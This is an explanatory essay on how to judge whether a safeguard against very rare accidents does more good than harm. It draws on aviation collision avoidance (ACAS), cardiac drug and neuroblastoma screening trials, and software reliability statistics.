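# How to judge a safeguard against an event too rare to count

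## What a net safety gain is and why counting accidents cannot show it

A safeguard is a device or procedure meant to prevent an accident. Most safeguards work by interrupting something, such as by stopping a machine or turning an aircraft off its course. The interruption can itself go wrong, so a safeguard may prevent some accidents and cause others. It brings a net safety gain only if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes. Anyone with good records can compare the two by counting accidents if they are common, but when they are very rare there is almost nothing to count, and people deciding whether to install or keep the safeguard need other grounds.

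The Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), which larger passenger aircraft carry, is a well-studied case. It picks up transponder signals from nearby aircraft and instructs the pilot to climb or descend when it calculates that one of them is about to come dangerously close. It works independently of equipment on the ground and is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. The manoeuvre usually moves the aircraft further apart, but it can also cause a collision between two aircraft that would have passed safely, either because a pilot followed the instruction or because one pilot followed it and the other did the opposite.

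Carpenter's *ACAS safety studies* (2004) reviewed the research for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and found consistently that ACAS reduces the risk of collision but does not eliminate it, and can itself cause collisions. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated the risk from two defects in one version of TCAS, the equipment that implements ACAS, at 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours. The collision over Überlingen is an example of one of these defects.

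In 1993 an expert panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization roughly estimated that, out of 100 collisions that would happen without ACAS, the system would prevent 93 and miss 7, and that it would cause 4 new ones. (The panel wrote "critical airmisses", which Carpenter considers a euphemism for collisions.) The 7 are unresolved risk, meaning accidents that would have happened anyway and that the safeguard fails to prevent. The 4 are induced risk, meaning accidents that happen only because the safeguard exists. How long it would take for the 100 to occur depends on the base rate, which is how often the accident would happen per unit of exposure without the safeguard. Exposure is the amount of activity in which the accident could happen, such as flight hours, people screened or queries to an AI model.

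Some induced risk comes from false activations, in which the safeguard acts when there is nothing to guard against. Most end harmlessly, but if they occur at a rate f and a fraction q of them end in an accident, they add f × q to the induced risk. This amount can be significant even when q is very small, if f is large enough.

A claim of net safety gain compares the risk with a safeguard to the risk without it. With few exceptions, the ACAS studies were designed to show only that there would be fewer collisions with the system than without it, not that the remaining risk was acceptable. The aviation panel had once set upper limits for unresolved and induced collisions, but it set them aside in 1993 as unhelpful, and Carpenter notes that ACAS never met them. A safety case addresses acceptability. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated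 use. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) is one example, covering the system's operation in European airspace. A safety case for a safeguard will normally need to include the comparative claim.

### The algebra

Write L for the base rate, e for the fraction of those accidents that the safeguard prevents, and h for the induced rate, meaning the number of new accidents it causes per unit of exposure. Without the safeguard the accident rate is L. With it, unresolved accidents occur at the rate L(1 − e) and induced ones at the rate h:

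accident rate with the safeguard = L(1 − e) + h

Dividing by L gives the risk ratio, the accident rate with the safeguard divided by the rate without it:

risk ratio = (1 − e) + h/L

Below 1, the safeguard is a net gain. Raynaud and Arino (2006), in *Final report on the safety of ACAS II in the European RVSM*, a study of the cruising altitudes at which European traffic flies 1,000 feet apart, divide the ratio in the same way into an unresolved part and an induced part. Setting the ratio equal to 1 and solving for L gives the break-even rate, the base rate at which the safeguard causes exactly as much harm as it prevents:

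break-even rate = h/e

A hypothetical device prevents nine accidents in ten (e = 0.9) and causes one new accident in every 100 million hours. Its break-even base rate is one accident in 90 million hours. The table shows its effect at four base rates, in accidents per billion hours.

| Base rate | Accidents without the device | Unresolved | Induced | Accidents with the device | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
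| 1 in 1 million hours | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 90 million hours | 11.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10 million the device removes four fifths of the accidents. Let the base rate fall tenfold, perhaps because air traffic control has improved, and the same device does net harm. Nothing about it has changed. Raynaud and Arino make this point about ACAS and ask analysts to report the underlying risk alongside every risk ratio. Carpenter takes the thought to its limit: an absolutely safe airspace would not need ACAS and would possibly be better off without it. (He adds that nobody has yet identified an airspace in which ACAS is not expected to help.)

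Air traffic control should still keep improving, and Carpenter suggests deciding in two steps so that it can. The first is to establish that a change in traffic procedures is safe without taking ACAS into account. The second is to check whether ACAS still lowers the risk in the new environment, and to stop operating it there if it does not.

The second row of the table shows how an accident record can mislead anyone who judges a safeguard by it. The device causes 10 of the 20 accidents that remain. An investigator who looked into each of them would correctly blame the device for half, even though it prevents nine accidents for every one it causes. Carpenter foresaw this problem for ACAS. He wrote that an authority that mandates the system is always likely to end up defending it against the charge of having caused a collision, but that an authority that declines to mandate it will sooner be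 accused of failing to prevent one.

So far an induced accident has counted the same as a prevented one. That is reasonable for ACAS, since both are collisions between aircraft. With other safeguards, the two harms differ in severity. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that detects pedestrians in images from a car's front camera. Missing a pedestrian is catastrophic because someone may be hurt. Detecting a pedestrian where there is none makes the car brake abruptly for no reason, which is serious but much less so. The paper points out that the usual measures of error in machine learning do not distinguish between the two mistakes.

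We can fix this by giving each harm a weight. Let a be the harm done by one accident of the kind the safeguard prevents, b the average harm done by one event of the kind it causes, and h now the rate of those events. The safeguard is a net gain when e × L × a is greater than h × b, so the break-even rate becomes (h/e) × (b/a). Suppose that a needless braking does, on average, one ten-thousandth of the harm of hitting a pedestrian, and that it happens once in 1,000 hours of driving. Needless braking then does as much harm as hitting one pedestrian every 10 million hours. If the system prevents nine strikes in ten, it breaks even at a base rate of one strike in about 9 million hours. Choosing the weights is harder than doing the arithmetic, because b/a is partly a judgement about how many bruised passengers equal one dead pedestrian, and accident records don't contain that judgement.

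### Two ways for induced harm to grow

The algebra has treated h as a fixed amount per hour. Whether that is right depends on where the induced accidents come from.

Some of the accidents a safeguard causes can arise only in an emergency. Raynaud and Arino define a near mid-air collision as any encounter in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. At that distance, any gap between them is luck, and analysts generally estimate that one such encounter in ten would be a collision. In the other nine, a badly timed manoeuvre can cause one. Accidents of this sort rise and fall with the number of emergencies, and so with the base rate. Others can arise in ordinary operation, when the safeguard acts on a situation that held no danger. These increase with total exposure, and having fewer emergencies does not reduce them.

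Write the induced rate as h = kL + g, where k is the number of new accidents per accident that would have happened anyway, and g is the rate of induced accidents in ordinary operation. The risk ratio is then

risk ratio = (1 − e) + k + g/L

If g is zero, L drops out. The safeguard is a net gain whenever e is greater than k, however rare the accident. If g is above zero, there is always some base rate low enough to make the safeguard harmful, namely g/(e − k), provided that e is greater than k. (If it is not, the safeguard does harm at every base rate.)

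The difference matters because the same results can fit both cases. Suppose two devices each prevent 90% of accidents and have a risk ratio of 0.2 at a base rate of 1 in 10 million hours. The first induces accidents only in emergencies (k = 0.1, g = 0), and the second only in ordinary operation (k = 0, g = 1 in 100 million). If the base rate falls tenfold, the first device's ratio stays at 0.2 while the second's rises to 1.1. Their ratios are identical at the higher rate, so telling the devices apart there requires knowing how the induced accidents happen.

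Carpenter argues that the risk induced by ACAS arises mostly in ordinary operation. He reasons that it depends on how often aircraft meet in ways that are difficult for the system to handle but would carry no risk of collision without it. This suggests that the induced risk does not depend on the base rate. Such meetings could happen in plenty of traffic. About two thirds of the encounters that Raynaud and Arino drew from radar recordings involved aircraft levelling off with the regulation 1,000 feet between them.

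### Why counting fails

Suppose that a fleet carries the safeguard and has no accidents. If an accident has probability p in each of n independent trials (an hour of flight, for example), the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. At the 95% confidence level, the largest p still compatible with seeing no accidents is the one that makes this chance 5%. Setting exp(−np) = 0.05 gives np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, so p is about 3/n.

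This is the rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended the rule to surgeons and advised them not to assume a technique is safe because it has had no complications so far. Ten million hours without an accident are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 accidents per 10 million hours. At the example's base rate of 1 per 10 million hours, a fleet with no safeguard would have a 37% chance of getting through the same hours without an accident.

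Industrial standards contain the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems. For the standard's most demanding level, which covers rates from one dangerous failure in 100 million hours down to one in a billion, the table requires 3 billion hours of failure-free operation at 95% confidence. Those hours count only if the software doesn't change and the pattern of use stays identical. Real safeguards seldom go unchanged for that long. The collision-avoidance logic of ACAS went through three versions between 1989 and 1997, and strictly speaking the count of hours restarts with each revision.

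The rule of three gives an upper limit for one rate, but a net gain depends on two, and comparing their limits can mislead. Suppose a protected fleet has flown 5 million hours and an unprotected one 10 million, with no accidents in either. The upper limits are 6 and 3 accidents per 10 million hours. The protected fleet's limit is twice as high only because that fleet flew half as long, so the difference is not evidence that the safeguard does harm. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing interventions this way can be incoherent, because the pessimism in each limit compounds when people combine them. Winkler, Smith and Fryback likewise caution in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that figures chosen to be conservative may backfire in later calculations.

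A handful of accidents gives only a rough estimate of the underlying risk. According to a table in McGill University's *intensity rates* (2022), a set of course notes, a single observed accident is compatible at the 95% level with a true expected number from 0.03 to 5.57, a nearly two hundredfold range. For two accidents, the range is 0.24 to 7.22. If a protected fleet had one accident and an unprotected fleet of the same size had two, the difference would therefore be little evidence of whether the safeguard had improved safety.

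How many accidents would be enough? Let the safeguard halve the accident rate, and ask for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (at the 5% level) if the effect is real. Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, and the square root of such a count has a variance of about 1/4 unless the expected number is very small. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71. For 80% power the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 of these standard deviations, which comes to 1.98. If M is the expected number of accidents in the unprotected group, the protected group of the same size can expect M/2. Then

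√M − √(M/2) = 0.293 × √M = 1.98

and M is about 46. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, which draws on the statistician Gerald van Belle, reaches 47 by a slightly different route and rounds it up to a "Rule of 50".

This number is manageable for a common event. The Columbia notes apply the rule to a drug that halves an 8% risk of heart attack over five years, and 625 patients in each group are enough. At one accident in 10 million hours, 46 expected accidents take 460 million hours in each group. EUROCONTROL equated its 2.7 collisions per 100 million flight hours with one collision every three years in European airspace, which implies roughly 12 million flight hours a year. Each group would therefore need nearly forty years of Europe's entire traffic. The invented base rate is also higher than the real one, which Raynaud and Arino estimated at 1.7 collisions per 100 million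 flight hours at European cruising altitudes. At that rate, each group would need about 2.7 billion hours.

Larger effects are easier to detect. For the device with a risk ratio of 0.2, the same formula gives only about 13 expected accidents in the unprotected group, or some 130 million hours per group. At the lower base rate, where the device does net harm and the ratio is 1.1, it gives about 1,650 expected accidents. At one accident per 100 million hours, that requires 165 billion hours in each group, more than 13,000 years of European traffic. Counting is weakest close to the break-even rate, where the decision is most in doubt, and a safeguard could do slightly more harm than good indefinitely without anyone being able to see it in the figures.

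All this assumes two comparable groups, which usually do not exist. Europe has required larger aircraft to carry ACAS since 2005, so no unprotected group remains. Even when there was one, it was partly protected, because, as Carpenter observes, an aircraft without ACAS gains some protection from nearby aircraft that have it.

Comparing the years before and after a mandate doesn't isolate its effect either. Europe completed the first phase of its ACAS mandate in March 2001 and the second in March 2006. In January 2002, between the two, it also reduced the standard vertical separation at cruising altitudes from 2,000 feet to 1,000. Any change in the number of collisions would therefore have had at least two possible causes. Interest in ACAS has also tended to become urgent just after a mid-air collision, and India introduced its mandate after a collision in 1996. A period that ends with a collision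 will tend to have a higher collision rate than the long-run average, and the rate would probably fall in the following years even without new equipment.

Investigating each accident does not solve the problem. Once ACAS is in general use, it will be involved in almost any collision, and Carpenter thinks it very difficult to determine afterwards whether it caused the collision or merely failed to prevent it. The collisions it prevented are even harder to find, because analysts would have to "observe and count non-events". He concludes that even with years of real experience, analysts must rely on the theoretical work they did before the system was introduced.

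Air traffic organisations now count losses of separation between aircraft, which are more frequent than mid-air collisions. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) reports that these losses came to serve as a proxy for the risk of collision as collisions became rarer. They are a surrogate outcome, an event that people measure in place of the accident itself. How well such events track accidents is disputed.

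### Six answers

People who judge safeguards against rare accidents have responded to this problem in six ways. The strictest view is that only observed outcomes can show a net gain, so the claim remains unproven when accidents are too few. Aviation analysts measure parts of the risk separately, such as how often aircraft come close and how pilots respond, and combine them in a model to calculate the risk ratio. Some reliability engineers start with whatever confidence they can justify before the system enters service, then add to it as the system runs without failure, using deliberately unfavourable assumptions. Medical researchers can avoid needing the base rate by working out the break-even rate and asking only whether a patient or population is above or below it. In AI safety, a number of developers and researchers turn to the safety case, a structured argument for the claim in which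 statistics are one kind of evidence among several. People who study complex systems are the least hopeful, because they think added safeguards tend to create new accidents, often of a kind that nobody thought to include in the calculation.

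## The view that only observed outcomes can show a net gain

On the strictest view, a claim of net gain has to rest on two observed totals, accidents with the safeguard and accidents without it. Anyone who has both totals doesn't need a theory of how the safeguard works, separate values for e and h, or a list of every way the safeguard might cause an accident. Without the totals, people have to show that the safeguard does its immediate job, that doing this job prevents accidents, and that the safeguard doesn't cause as many accidents in other ways. Tests usually cover little more than the immediate job.

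Two groups hold versions of this view. The evidence-based medicine movement ranks medical evidence by how well it guards against error. *How to conduct research on overdiagnosis*, a keynote paper from a conference of general practice researchers, ranks good randomised trials first, studies that follow groups of people over time next, and simulations and statistical models that nobody has checked against data last. Software reliability researchers reached a similar position by calculating how long a test would have to run.

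### Drugs that did their immediate job

Some heart attack survivors have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these patients have a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs can suppress the extra beats. In June 1987, investigators at 27 centres began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing the beats saves lives.

The investigators first gave each patient a drug (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and recorded the heartbeat. The drug's immediate purpose was to suppress extra beats, and only patients in whom it did so entered the main comparison. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had entered the comparison.

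The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that, over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), causing roughly one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo.

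The investigators went on testing moricizine, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the protocol to enrol patients at higher risk. They stopped that part in August 1991, again because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record.

A doctor treating these patients one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the harm. The patients' heart recordings looked better, their recent heart attacks offered an obvious explanation for each death, and some patients on a placebo died too. CAST doesn't establish how often a warning sign misleads people in this way, but it shows that this can happen even when the sign predicts the accident and the safeguard removes the sign.

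### Screening that found harmless tumours

Neuroblastoma is a rare tumour of nerve cells that mainly affects young children. About 90% of patients have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine, and doctors cure about 90% of children who fall ill before 18 months of age. A urine test that caught the tumour early therefore seemed almost certain to save lives. Doctors in Kyoto began testing infants in 1973, and Japan extended the programme nationwide in the mid-1980s. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, cites a 1984 report that survival among patients had risen from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began in Kyoto, which must have encouraged many doctors.

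Survival is the share of diagnosed patients who live. It rises when doctors prevent deaths, but also when they diagnose more patients who were never going to die. Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening* explains that neuroblastoma is one of the few cancers that sometimes disappear without treatment. Finding such a tumour is overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Suppose that doctors diagnose 100 children and 50 of them die. Screening then finds another 100 children whose tumours would have vanished, and treatment kills three of them. Survival rises from 50% to 73.5% even though three more children have died.

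Two non-randomised studies instead compared deaths in whole populations. Quebec offered the test to all its infants, and the investigators used areas without screening as controls. In Germany, six states offered screening and the other ten served as controls. Woods (2021) gives the results of both studies in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*.

| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
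| Age at the test | 3 weeks and 6 months | 1 year |
| Children in the screened area | about 500,000 | 2.6 million |
| Share who took the test | 91% and 74% | 61% |
| Diagnoses | 118, against 54.5 expected | about double |
| Deaths per 100,000, screened area | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Deaths per 100,000, control areas | 3.3 to 5.3 | 3.8 |

Screening doubled the number of children with a diagnosis but made no detectable difference to the number who died. It also didn't reduce the number of advanced cases. According to Woods, this is because the test mostly found tumours that would have regressed or that mild treatment would have cured anyway. The dangerous tumours grow too fast for a screening test to catch, resist treatment even when small, or don't release the chemicals the test detects.

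The German figures also show some of the harm. Science News' *No benefit from screening* reports that 149 of the 1,476,000 children tested had neuroblastoma, and three of those died of complications of treatment. These three deaths may be induced risk, though nobody can know whether the tumours would have killed the children. Another 55 children tested negative and developed the disease later, and the 14 of them who died count as unresolved risk. *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (2002) puts overdiagnosis at 7 cases per 100,000 children. Since screening found about ten tumours per 100,000, around two thirds of the children it identified probably had nothing to gain. False activations were far more common. Cigna's *Neuroblastoma Screening*, a copy of a US National Cancer Institute summary, reports that 8.4% of positive tests were real cases, so about eleven in twelve were false.

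Some evidence favoured screening. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* reported that screened infants had nearly five times as many diagnoses as unscreened ones before their first birthday, but 60% fewer advanced cases at ages one to four. If screening caused that drop, it should have prevented deaths. But the study compared children whose parents had accepted the test with children who weren't tested, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The studies with planned control areas found no such drop. Japan ended its programme. Researchers later estimated that waiting for the Quebec results had spared 9,200 children in the United States and Canada unnecessary treatment.

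### A billion hours without a failure

These studies worked because there were enough deaths to count. At the control areas' death rate, about 100 of 2.6 million German children would be expected to die, twice the number the Rule of 50 requires. The software researchers considered systems whose target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the usual requirement for critical systems in airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not extravagant. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about one chance in ten of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

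Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what a test would involve. They take a computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. If failures arrive at a constant rate, its mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

One copy of a system that fails on average once in 10 billion hours would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114,000 years, and testing ten thousand would cut it to 114 years. But a single failure would provide little information about the true rate. To distinguish the system reliably from one that fails ten times as often, testers would have to wait for about three failures, which would take ten thousand copies about 342 years. If the target were one failure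 in a billion hours, these times would be a tenth as long.

Littlewood and Strigini start from a test in which nothing fails. Suppose that an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, which they represent by giving every rate equal weight, and that the system has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a billion hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next billion. To be 99% confident that the mean time to failure is at least a billion hours, we would need about 4.6 billion failure-free hours. This number comes from the formula behind the figures that *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives for less demanding systems.

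An observer who already thinks well of the system can manage with fewer hours, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that the system will last a million hours and has seen it run for a thousand. The odds have to be close to even before the test begins. (Later work on how to justify and limit such opinions belongs to a different answer to the problem.)

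Using the record of faults already found and fixed does not make the testing time practical. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the improvement and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on six experimental programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the fitted curve implied that each further fix would cut it to about a quarter. At that pace, 23 fixes would bring the program within the target. But a fault has to appear before anyone can fix it, and each one takes about four times as long to appear as the one before. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running. For the six programs, the corresponding times range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, and these estimates assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

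Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a real command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure the system had achieved by then, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also note that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how bad the new fault might be.

Redundancy could make failures much rarer, but only if the redundant parts fail independently, and experiments cannot establish that at the reliability required. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli show, the chance of failure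 in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. Testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which is as hard as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. They could run three versions for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the versions were independent, when the true rate of joint failures was a thousand times what independence predicts. Experiments can refute independence, and have done so for less reliable programs.

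A good development process doesn't supply the missing evidence either. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the next one has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding, given no prior opinion about the method. After ten successes, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of failing, and few methods have ten demonstrated successes at this level. Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification can remove some doubts, but the specification may not match the world in which the program runs.

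All this concerns software that controls something, but the same problem arises in measuring how often a safeguard causes the event it is meant to prevent. To show with 95% confidence that ACAS causes collisions at less than the base rate for European cruising altitudes (1.7 per 100 million flight hours), its operators would need about 180 million flight hours without a collision caused by ACAS, or about 15 years of European traffic.

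### What the standard leaves undecided

An authority that accepts only observed outcomes can never approve adding or removing a safeguard against the rarest accidents, because either decision depends on comparing accident totals with and without it. Given the same evidence, such an authority would keep ACAS in Europe and refuse to introduce it in an airspace that lacks it.

Defenders of the view can answer that it only limits what people may claim, and that people may still act under uncertainty if they admit to it. That is fair, but the authority still has to decide, and calling a safeguard "unproven" doesn't help it choose. A screening programme approaches healthy people who did not ask for help, so doctors have good reason to hold back until they know that it does more good than harm. Aviation lacks this reason to hold back, because an authority deciding on ACAS risks collisions whichever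 way it decides.

Even a very large trial can leave the question open. The German study could have detected a halving of deaths from neuroblastoma. Detecting a 10% fall would take about 1,500 expected deaths in the control group, by the formula that gave the Rule of 50, which means about 39 million children in each group.

The argument from testing is also weaker for some parts of the problem than for others. A safeguard that acts only in an emergency has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. Engineers can simulate demands much faster than real emergencies arrive. Littlewood calculates that 4,600 simulated demands without a failure give 99% confidence that this probability is no worse than one in 1,000. Testing may therefore be well able to establish the fraction of accidents that a safeguard prevents, provided that the simulated demands resemble real ones.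 The strict view is strongest about induced risk, the risk that the safeguard causes accidents in ordinary operation. Testing cannot establish the rate of these accidents, because the risk builds up hour by hour.

This view prefers controlled trials, so their poor record of quantifying the harm that interventions cause is a problem for it. *Quantification of harms in cancer screening trials* (Heleno, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 57 randomised trials with 3.4 million participants. More than 80% of the trials gave figures for deaths from the cancer being screened for, but only four (7%) quantified overdiagnosis and two (4%) quantified false positives.

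Heleno and colleagues counted a harm only if a trial reported it for both groups, which is a demanding test. Unscreened people can hardly have a false positive, and if figures for the screened group alone are enough, the share of trials reporting false positives rises to 32%. The share reporting overdiagnosis reaches 16% if figures in the discussion sections count too. That still leaves most trials without a number for either harm. Later reviews are not much more encouraging. *Physical harms in colorectal cancer screening* (Bie, Martiny and colleagues, 2025) found that 24 trials reported a median of four out of 17 kinds of physical harm. In *Quantification of overdiagnosis in randomised trials of cancer screening* (2023), Voss, Krag and colleagues tried to calculate overdiagnosis from the trials. Only one trial had a low risk of bias throughout. After excluding the trials with the most serious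 flaws, they estimated overdiagnosis at 17% to 38%, depending on the screening programme, and thought the true extent was probably higher.

Much of this is neglect, which better trials could correct. CAST revealed the harm because its investigators counted deaths from every cause, so nobody had to predict how the drugs might kill. This works only when the same count captures both the harm and the benefit. Needless surgery on a healthy person seldom appears in a table of deaths, so someone has to decide in advance to look for it. A few vaccine trials have been large enough to look for one particular rare harm, which their designers already suspected.

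### Advice for when no trial is possible

In medicine, the advice is mostly to test a safeguard before everyone has it. When Quebec's study began, others in North America were calling for general screening without further investigation. Japan had already done this, and *Should We Screen Newborns for Neuroblastoma?* says the way Japan introduced its programme made it impossible to judge any effect on deaths. If a safeguard cannot reach everyone at once, its sponsors should use the delay to compare people who have it with people who do not. Where randomising individuals is impractical, they can compare whole regions, as in Quebec and Germany.

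Butler and Finelli see two options for accidents too rare for any comparison, and find neither appealing. One is to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach, and the other is to stop claiming to have measured reliability. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend formal mathematical proof, applied to systems designed to be simple enough for it. Aviation's software guidance sets no numerical requirement for software errors and relies on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice gives far less assurance than is needed. A later version of the guidance, which Daniels and Tudor quote, still offers no method for predicting software's reliability from how it was developed, because no available method deserves confidence.

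Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design systems so that safety doesn't depend on a failure rate too low to prove. They cite draft guidance for British nuclear power stations under which no one may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection has to come from separate equipment, preferably simple. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, for example, the software-based protection system was originally supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the experts who assessed it agreed that the evidence supported only one failure in 1,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 was good enough.

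They are sceptical of replacing part of an existing system that is known to be safe enough with a computer that would have to be ultra-reliable to keep it so. They would consider a computer meant to make things substantially safer, such as aircraft controls that guard against some pilot errors, but would credit it only with the modest reliability that someone can demonstrate. Even the requirement that a new device should not increase the risk can be hard to check. In their example, an alarm's effect on safety depends on how often it misses a danger, how often it sounds for nothing and how well its operators are trained, so comparing a new alarm with the old one is easy only if they behave almost identically.

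## The view that risk can be built up from measurable parts: collision avoidance in aviation

Aviation authorities introduced ACAS without waiting for the evidence that the strict view demands. Their analysts agree that collisions are too rare to count, but the events that lead to one are much more common. Two aircraft have to fly towards each other at matching heights, and then the equipment has to give poor advice or a pilot has to ignore good advice. Radar stations and flight recorders routinely capture these events, so analysts can measure each kind separately, combine them in a simulation and calculate the accident rate with and without the system. The result depends on how well they measured each kind of event and whether they left any out.

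### How ACAS works and how it can cause a collision

When EUROCONTROL wrote its safety case in 2011, TCAS II was the only equipment on the market that met the international ACAS standard. Once a second, the equipment checks the distance and height of every nearby aircraft whose transponder reports its altitude. If another aircraft is on course to come too close, the pilot hears a traffic advisory, which is a prompt to look for it. If the danger persists, the pilot hears a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, to descend or to limit the rate of climb or descent. The resolution advisory comes at most 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest.

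The instructions are always vertical, because the equipment cannot track sideways movement accurately enough. If both aircraft carry ACAS, the two units exchange messages so that one pilot climbs while the other descends. At cruising altitudes, the advice is designed to produce a vertical gap of at least 600 feet. The equipment keeps recalculating and can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advice. In the version that EUROCONTROL assessed, the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, and the designers assumed the pilot would start within five seconds and accelerate up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

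The designers had to decide how early the system should act. If it waits too long, the pilot has no time to move the aircraft, but if it acts early, it will often respond to aircraft that were going to pass safely. They accepted many false activations so that the manoeuvre could be gentle. According to an article by the Flight Safety Foundation, more than 80% of TCAS II alerts concern aircraft that are intentionally and safely separated.

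Coordination between the two aircraft makes the system more effective, but it also creates the main way ACAS causes collisions. One pilot follows the system's advice while the other, perhaps obeying a controller, does the opposite of what it advised, as happened over Überlingen in 2002. In Raynaud and Arino's simulations of typical operation at European cruising altitudes, every near mid-air collision that ACAS induced happened this way.

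Their results for a single aircraft show that its collision risk depends heavily on whether the pilot follows the advice. In an airspace where other aircraft carry ACAS, a pilot who typically follows full advice has 12.4% of the risk of one who has switched the equipment to traffic advisories only. A pilot who leaves full advice on but ignores it has 109% of that risk, and would be safer with traffic advisories only. The other aircraft's equipment is designed to assume that both pilots will comply, so its advice is less effective when one of them doesn't.

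### From radar recordings to simulated collisions

Raynaud and Arino began with about 1,310 days of radar recordings, made between January 2002 and July 2004, which covered 1.72 million flight hours between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. They searched for pairs of aircraft that came close to each other, using criteria slightly wider than those of ACAS. After they discarded radar errors and certain military flights, 1,131 encounters remained, or about one every 1,500 flight hours.

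In 241 of these, at least one pilot had visibly reacted to what was probably a resolution advisory. The analysts redrew the flight paths without that reaction. As far as they could, they kept the late manoeuvres pilots had made for other reasons, such as a controller's instruction. This let them estimate what would have happened in the same airspace without ACAS, which they could not observe directly because Europe had made ACAS mandatory.

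The redrawn encounters could not serve as the test because in most of them the aircraft passed so far apart horizontally that they would not have collided however the pilots climbed or descended. Raynaud and Arino therefore used the recordings to update an encounter model, a set of statistical tables that describe how often aircraft of each type meet at each altitude, how fast they climb or descend, whether they cross each other's altitude and how far apart they pass. A computer can draw any number of artificial encounters from such tables, all with the aircraft on course to pass very close horizontally. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for air traffic research, used the same technique to assess ACAS Xa, a newer system, and said it did so because ACAS alerts are rare.

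The analysts then ran the real collision-avoidance software on the artificial encounters. They needed two further models to make the results realistic.

One model describes how pilots respond. Four European airlines supplied recordings of about 80 resolution advisories. Pilots had responded to about 90% of those that called for a change of course, after delays of roughly three to eight seconds and at widely varying rates of climb or descent. Raynaud and Arino turned these reactions into 33 typical responses, including doing nothing. In about 60 usable recordings from the early 1990s, pilots had reacted less than half the time, and none of their reactions was close to what the designers expected.

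The other model describes errors in altimeters. If an altimeter reads 100 feet too high, the software may calculate a vertical gap that doesn't exist. Three ground stations had measured the true heights of passing aircraft, and the altimeter errors had a standard deviation of about 65 feet.

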